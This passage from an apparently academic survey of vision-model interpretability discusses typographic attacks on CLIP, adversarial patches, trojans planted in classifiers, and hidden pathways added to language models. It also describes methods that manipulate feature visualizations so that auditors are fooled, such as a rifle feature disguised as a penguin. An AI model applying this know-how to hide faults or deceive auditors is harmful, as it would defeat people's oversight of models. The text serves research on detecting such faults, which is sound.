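Switching off the text heads makes a model worse at reading. ViT-B's score on the reading test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and losses ranged from about 8 to 30 percentage points across all models and two lengths of word list. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it. A pharmacy that sorts photographs of medicine boxes, for example, needs the printed names because two boxes may otherwise look alike.

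Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their method reduces the model's ability to read. Their adaptive version protects accuracy on pictures without text, but it is designed to suppress the heads when text appears, so it will probably interfere with reading too.

Chat models offer some evidence that a system can read well without being misled by written words. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scored 34% on its own. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 58%, and the 34-billion model scored 85%. The encoder's output must still contain information about the object, and a larger language model seems to make better use of it. Larger language models also did better on reading tests.

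Switching off the selected heads helps chat models much less than it helps CLIP. In one version of Google's Gemma 3, it raised accuracy on the easiest set of attacked pictures from 49.9% to 52.3%, and in the InternVL3.5 models it made almost no difference. On two of three sets of attacked pictures, switching off random heads in the same layers of Gemma worked about as well.

### Removing an error without understanding it

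Blurring the words protected every CLIP model better than Dyslexify did, and it requires no knowledge of how the network works. So removing an error doesn't show that anyone has explained it.

Changing the network can also remove the error by luck. Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of heads in each of five CLIP models. Depending on the model, this changed accuracy under attack by an average of −5 to +8 percentage points, but the best random set in each model raised it by 12 to 17 points. The sets selected by clarity raised it by 13 to 23 points and did better than every random set, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. The random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by more than the selected sets did, with an average loss of 4 to 12 points.

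Successful predictions are better evidence of understanding. Goh and colleagues used their descriptions of units to find words that would mislead the model. Hufe and colleagues could make the attacks stronger as well as weaker. We would also expect the loss of reading ability if the selected heads carry text.

Blurring also gives a rough idea of how much of the error the heads explain. In ViT-B, blurring recovered 21.6 points of accuracy and Dyslexify recovered 19.9, or 92% as much. In ViT-G, blurring recovered 32.9 points and Dyslexify 22.1, or 67% as much. Some of the remaining influence may pass through heads that the search couldn't remove without harming ordinary accuracy. The altered ViT-G still picked the right word in 51% of the reading tests, so text also reaches the class token by other routes.

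The heads also don't explain why a written word outweighs a visible object. Units that respond to both a thing and its name are a plausible reason, but Goh and colleagues found them in convolutional versions of CLIP, while Hufe and colleagues studied vision transformers. Neither team traced a word through one network, from the heads that bring it in to a unit that also responds to the thing it names.

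## Testing an interpretation with images built to fool the network

A correct description of a feature should predict errors that nobody has seen yet. Goh and colleagues started from descriptions of units and chose words such as "meow" to mislead CLIP. Researchers can also start from an attack. They build an image that fools the network, infer a description from it, and test that description with ordinary objects.

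### Attacks that people can describe

Projected gradient descent is of little use for testing an interpretation because its changes to the pixels look like noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) instead used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures from random numbers. They altered the activations in one of its layers and used the remaining layers to generate the image. Those layers have learned to produce objects and textures, so the alteration tends to appear as something like a coloured ball instead of speckle.

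In the version that generally worked best, BigGAN draws a square patch and a program pastes it over one-sixteenth of a photograph. The procedure searches for the alteration δ that minimizes the average of

L( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y_target ) + R

The function A applies a transformation t, such as a blur or a rotation, to the patch and pastes it into photograph x at position l. C is the classifier under attack, and the loss L is low when C outputs the target class. Because the average covers many photographs, positions and transformations, the patch can't depend on the details of one picture.

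R keeps the patch recognizable. One term discourages noise by penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Three optional terms disguise the patch. The first rewards patches that a network trained to tell generated pictures from photographs classifies as real. The second rewards patches that a second classifier confidently assigns to some class, and the third penalizes them if that class is the target. Without this last penalty, the procedure could get the answer "fly" by drawing a fly, which would be uninformative.

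Pasting in a shrunken photograph of the target class gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%. Casper and colleagues printed the best ten of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack, to see whether the generated patches work outside the computer. The average confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation just as large, so the patches must have worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others.

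### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

In one case, the researchers wanted to know what would make a ResNet-50 mistake a bee for a fly. The patches they generated for photographs of bees contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network mistakes a bee for a fly when colourful balls are beside it. But the circles might have been irrelevant, with the patches working through a faint pattern that nobody noticed. To test this, the researchers pasted a picture of a traffic light, a real object with coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. Nobody had optimized the traffic light to fool this network, so a hidden pattern made for that purpose can't explain the result.

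Feature visualization probably would not have revealed this. When the researchers generated images to maximize the class score for "fly", they found little sign of traffic lights. Such images show what is typical of flies in general, while the patches show what has to be added to a picture of a bee for the network to classify it as a fly.

The test is less severe than the 97% suggests. For most attacks, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves ten natural objects, and they show only the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object most raised the network's confidence in the target class. If pasting in any object made the network label 12% of bees as flies, 50 photographs would yield about six examples by chance. A fairer test would also paste unrelated objects of the same size into all 50 photographs and compare the average effects. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof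 of concept.

### Planting faults and looking for them

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's errors, so nobody can say how many an interpretability tool has missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting errors themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 to give wrong answers whenever certain triggers appear. Each such fault is called a trojan, and they planted four of each kind below for people to find.

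| Trigger | Change to the training set | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Paste a small picture into 1 image in 3,000 and change the label | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redraw 1 image in 3,000 in the style of another picture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Relabel about 1 image in 1,500 that already contains the object | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

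They first tried 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. Saliency does better when the planted fault is simpler. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to rely on a marker in one corner of its training images. On marked test images, a basic saliency map peaked in that corner 96% of the time, and Grad-CAM, a smoother variant, did so every time. On images without the marker, the figures were 56% and 92%. The book counts the higher figure in favour of Grad-CAM, since the network still depends on the corner. But someone with only the unmarked images would see a heatmap highlighting ordinary background, and would have to guess what the network had learned to rely on there.

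Methods that generate images don't need pictures that contain the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues compared nine such methods, including two of their own. One of these, SNAFUE, automates the step from the coloured circles to the traffic light. It searches a collection of natural pictures for those that activate the network most like the generated patches, and keeps the ones that fool it best. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and picked the trigger from eight options. They were right 49% of the time with the best method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked in general for the style triggers. Visualizing internal units that strongly support the target class helped people less than visualizing the class score itself, which is discouraging for efforts to find faults one unit at a time.

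The same network also contained four secret trojans, which were the subject of a contest. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that one of the five entries beat the 49% record. That entry and one other identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other entries found three, and SNAFUE found one. The style triggers remained hard to find.

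Both entries that found all four planted faults compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, uses CLIP to turn words into directions in the network's activations, then lists the words that affect a class score more in the faulty network than in the clean one. Someone interpreting an ordinary network has no clean copy, because the errors came from its training. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural ones may be harder to find.

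*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer benchmark of 130 models with 18 types of planted fault. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that lowers the score when some attribute is missing, so that a bird, for example, scores high only on a beach. An AI agent then looks for the attribute. It edits and generates pictures until it reaches a description, predicts which new pictures will score high or low, and starts again if the scores don't separate as predicted. In one run, the agent concluded that a model detects teddy bears best in educational settings, but its test pictures scored highest when a child was playing with the bear, so it revised the description. Agents that checked their descriptions this way did significantly better than agents that didn't.

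The agent also found faults that nobody had planted. It reported that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, a detector trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. That reliance would make it more likely to miss people who cross where there is no crosswalk. The benchmark's planted faults, however, are in a separate program outside the detector, so an agent could find all 130 without learning anything about internal features.

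### How much a successful attack proves

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues see a close relationship between interpretability and adversarial robustness. The argument for studying them together goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who understands a network can predict how to fool it, so a successful attack can be evidence of understanding.
2. An attack that people can describe shows what the network associates with a class.
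3. Training on attacks makes a network more robust and often makes its features easier to read.
4. So progress on either problem should help with the other.

The third premise has some support. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues got more readable patches when the second classifier was adversarially trained. They also trained networks to distinguish similar classes, such as alligators and crocodiles, using pictures half of which contained their attacks, and accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points. But an adversarially trained network, like the networks retrained to use shape, is a different network from the original, so its readable features don't explain the original's errors.

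The first premise needs a restriction, because projected gradient descent fools networks without anyone understanding them. An attack counts as evidence only if someone designed it from a description, using pictures that fit that description but not its rivals. The traffic light only partly meets this standard. It has coloured circles, but it is also a dark upright box and covers some of the bee. Pasting in a grey traffic light and then some coloured balls would show which of these properties matters.

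Even a description that passes every such test can leave most of the network's errors unexplained. The ResNet-50 with the planted faults had 16 triggers. An interpreter who found the fork could use it to make the network repeatedly misclassify images as "cicada" and still know nothing about the other 15. The success rate of an attack measures only how often the predicted errors occur. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows what share of the network's errors were predicted.

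Predictions about changes inside the network can also succeed through the wrong mechanism, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) demonstrates with language models. The paper adds hidden pathways to four models that are inactive on every ordinary test prompt but activate when an intervention pushes the activations out of their natural range. One intervention it tests is DAS, which searches for a part of a layer where patching changes the answer as predicted. On one task, for three of the four kinds of hidden pathway, most of DAS's successes ran through the planted pathways in every model. Checking whether the patched activations resembled natural ones didn't reliably expose these cases, and on that task some of the wrong-mechanism successes looked more natural than the rest. A patch that produces the predicted answer is therefore weaker evidence than an object that does so when pasted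 into many photographs, although those edited photographs aren't natural either.

### A feather unit that displays a donut

The tools that suggest descriptions can themselves be fooled. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that fires on photographs of feathers but whose feature visualization shows a donut. They took the feather unit F and the donut unit D from InceptionV1 and added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualization. With a large constant k, the new unit A amounts to

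A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Since E is 1, the first term is ReLU(−99) = 0 and the second is 8, so A behaves like the feather unit. During visualization, E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. Maximizing A therefore produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. In a ResNet-50, they used no classifier and instead added components that output zero on all natural images but dominate the output at the much higher activations that visualization reaches. The visualizations of all 512 units in a layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

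Few networks contain such a trap, so it matters more whether visualizations are reliable in ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations at each layer of an unaltered InceptionV1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

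Some of this difference is harmless. Photographs of cats often include sofas and carpets, which a visualization that isolates the cat should leave out. But the middle layers contain units for parts of objects, and a picture that explains how the network recognizes cats should activate the units for parts of cats. The result is good evidence against treating a visualization as a typical case, but weaker evidence against using one to suggest a description that the interpreter then tests another way.

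Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what visualization can guarantee. Suppose an interpreter knows the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and both activations, say 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image can never be wrong by more than 5. No method of using those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because some other unit has the same two images and activations but responds quite differently to other images. The interpreter can't even be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to 10 or to 0. This holds even if the network was trained in the ordinary way.

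A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but an interpreter may do much better on a typical unit. Interpreters also tend to look at more than two images. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualization to explore a network, though not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining it with dataset images.

### A penguin in place of a rifle

An auditor could spot the extra units in a fooling circuit by inspecting the architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, leave the architecture alone and only retrain the weights. Their method exploits the fact that visualization starts from random noise of a known kind. They change the feature's response to images on the way from that noise to a picture q* of their choice, so that the gradient at any such image q is γ(q* − q), which points straight at q*. With a step size α,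 each step then gives

qₙₑₓₜ = q + αγ(q* − q)

If αγ is 0.1, every step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of the original distance is left. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on photographs close to what they were.

In the main case, a weapon detector built on CLIP classifies every assault rifle as "non-weapon". An auditor who visualized the feature behind this answer would see a rifle and become suspicious. After the manipulation, the visualization shows a penguin. The feature still separates rifles from other pictures perfectly, and the detector still recognizes 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before. The feature did change a little, going from no better than chance at picking out penguins to slightly better.

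Photographs reveal the manipulation. Bareeva and colleagues ranked test images by how strongly they activate the feature, and the top 100 before and after the manipulation shared about 91 images. None of the top 100 showed a penguin. In a second case, they made the visualization of a "wolf spider" unit show a Dalmatian, and the two lists shared about 72 images. Someone interpreting a network normally sees only one version of it, so they can't compare the lists, but they can still notice that the photographs show rifles while the visualization shows a penguin.

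This check only works if the collection includes the relevant pictures. If it has no rifles, the top photographs will show whatever comes closest, and the penguin may not look out of place. Others have shown that retraining can manipulate the top photographs too. Photographs also can't separate a snout from the dog around it, which is the problem visualization was supposed to solve. When the photographs and the visualization disagree, the interpreter can paste penguins and rifles into neutral scenes and see which makes the feature fire.

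### Samples instead of extremes

Some of these problems come from looking only at extremes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to ask how a feature would change the whole population of natural images if stronger activations made an image more likely. If p(x) is how common an image is and s(x) is the feature's activation, the new population is

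q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have an activation of 2, and 1% have an activation of 5. With β = 1, these shares become about 30%, 22% and 49%. The strongest group now dominates, but the moderate images are still there. A list of top images would drop them, and ordinary feature visualization might settle on something that doesn't occur among natural images at all. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all populations with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images.

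The method draws samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, and nudges the picture towards a higher activation at each step. The researchers tested it on 100 features of the image encoder DINOv3. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning. The people's average score was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO (a recent form of feature visualization), and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts.

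The pictures are clearer, and they activate the features about as strongly as the others. But the raters judged only whether a set had an obvious common theme. Nobody used the themes to predict the features' responses to new photographs, so the scores don't show that the descriptions are correct. The nudges also follow the feature's gradient, as projected gradient descent does, and could add a faint pattern to a picture that looks like a heart or a wing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that the method favours natural-looking pictures and so may miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

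### Explanations with the form of an attack

A bank's computer turns down a loan, and the applicant asks why. One possible answer is that the income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 the bank would have approved the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that it has the same formal definition as an adversarial example. Both are the input x′ that solves

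minimize d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y

where x is the original input, y is the original answer, and d measures the size of the change. Yet the loan example explains the decision, while the altered panda only puzzles people.

Wachter and colleagues knew that counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples, and gave two reasons why they differ. The first is that adversarial examples use the wrong distance measure, one that allows tiny changes to thousands of values, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. Browne and Swift reply that researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and that such a change explains nothing either. The second reason is that adversarial images aren't possible states of the world. But people can print these images and photograph them, and the photographs still fool networks.

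Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changed numbers mean. Unlike the redness of one pixel, "income" means something to the applicant. In a counterfactual they imagine about a unit inside the network, the network labelled a picture "building" because unit 41435, which generally fires on hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". If interpreters could find out what such units mean, the method that produces adversarial examples would produce explanations.

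This accounts for the panda, but the explanation then depends on the description "hubcaps". Browne and Swift take a unit to mean whatever it reliably correlates with, which brings back the disjunction problem. Setting the unit to 0.87 by hand could also change the answer through a pathway that no real hubcap would activate.

Being able to describe the change in words is not enough either. Anyone could describe the coloured circles in the generated patch on the bee, but the patch might still have worked through a pattern that nobody saw. The traffic light made the circles a better explanation because it also changed the answer, although it had not been generated as the patch had. By the same standard, the claim about unit 41435 would explain the label "building" only if adding real hubcaps to the picture raised the unit's activation and moved the answer towards "car".
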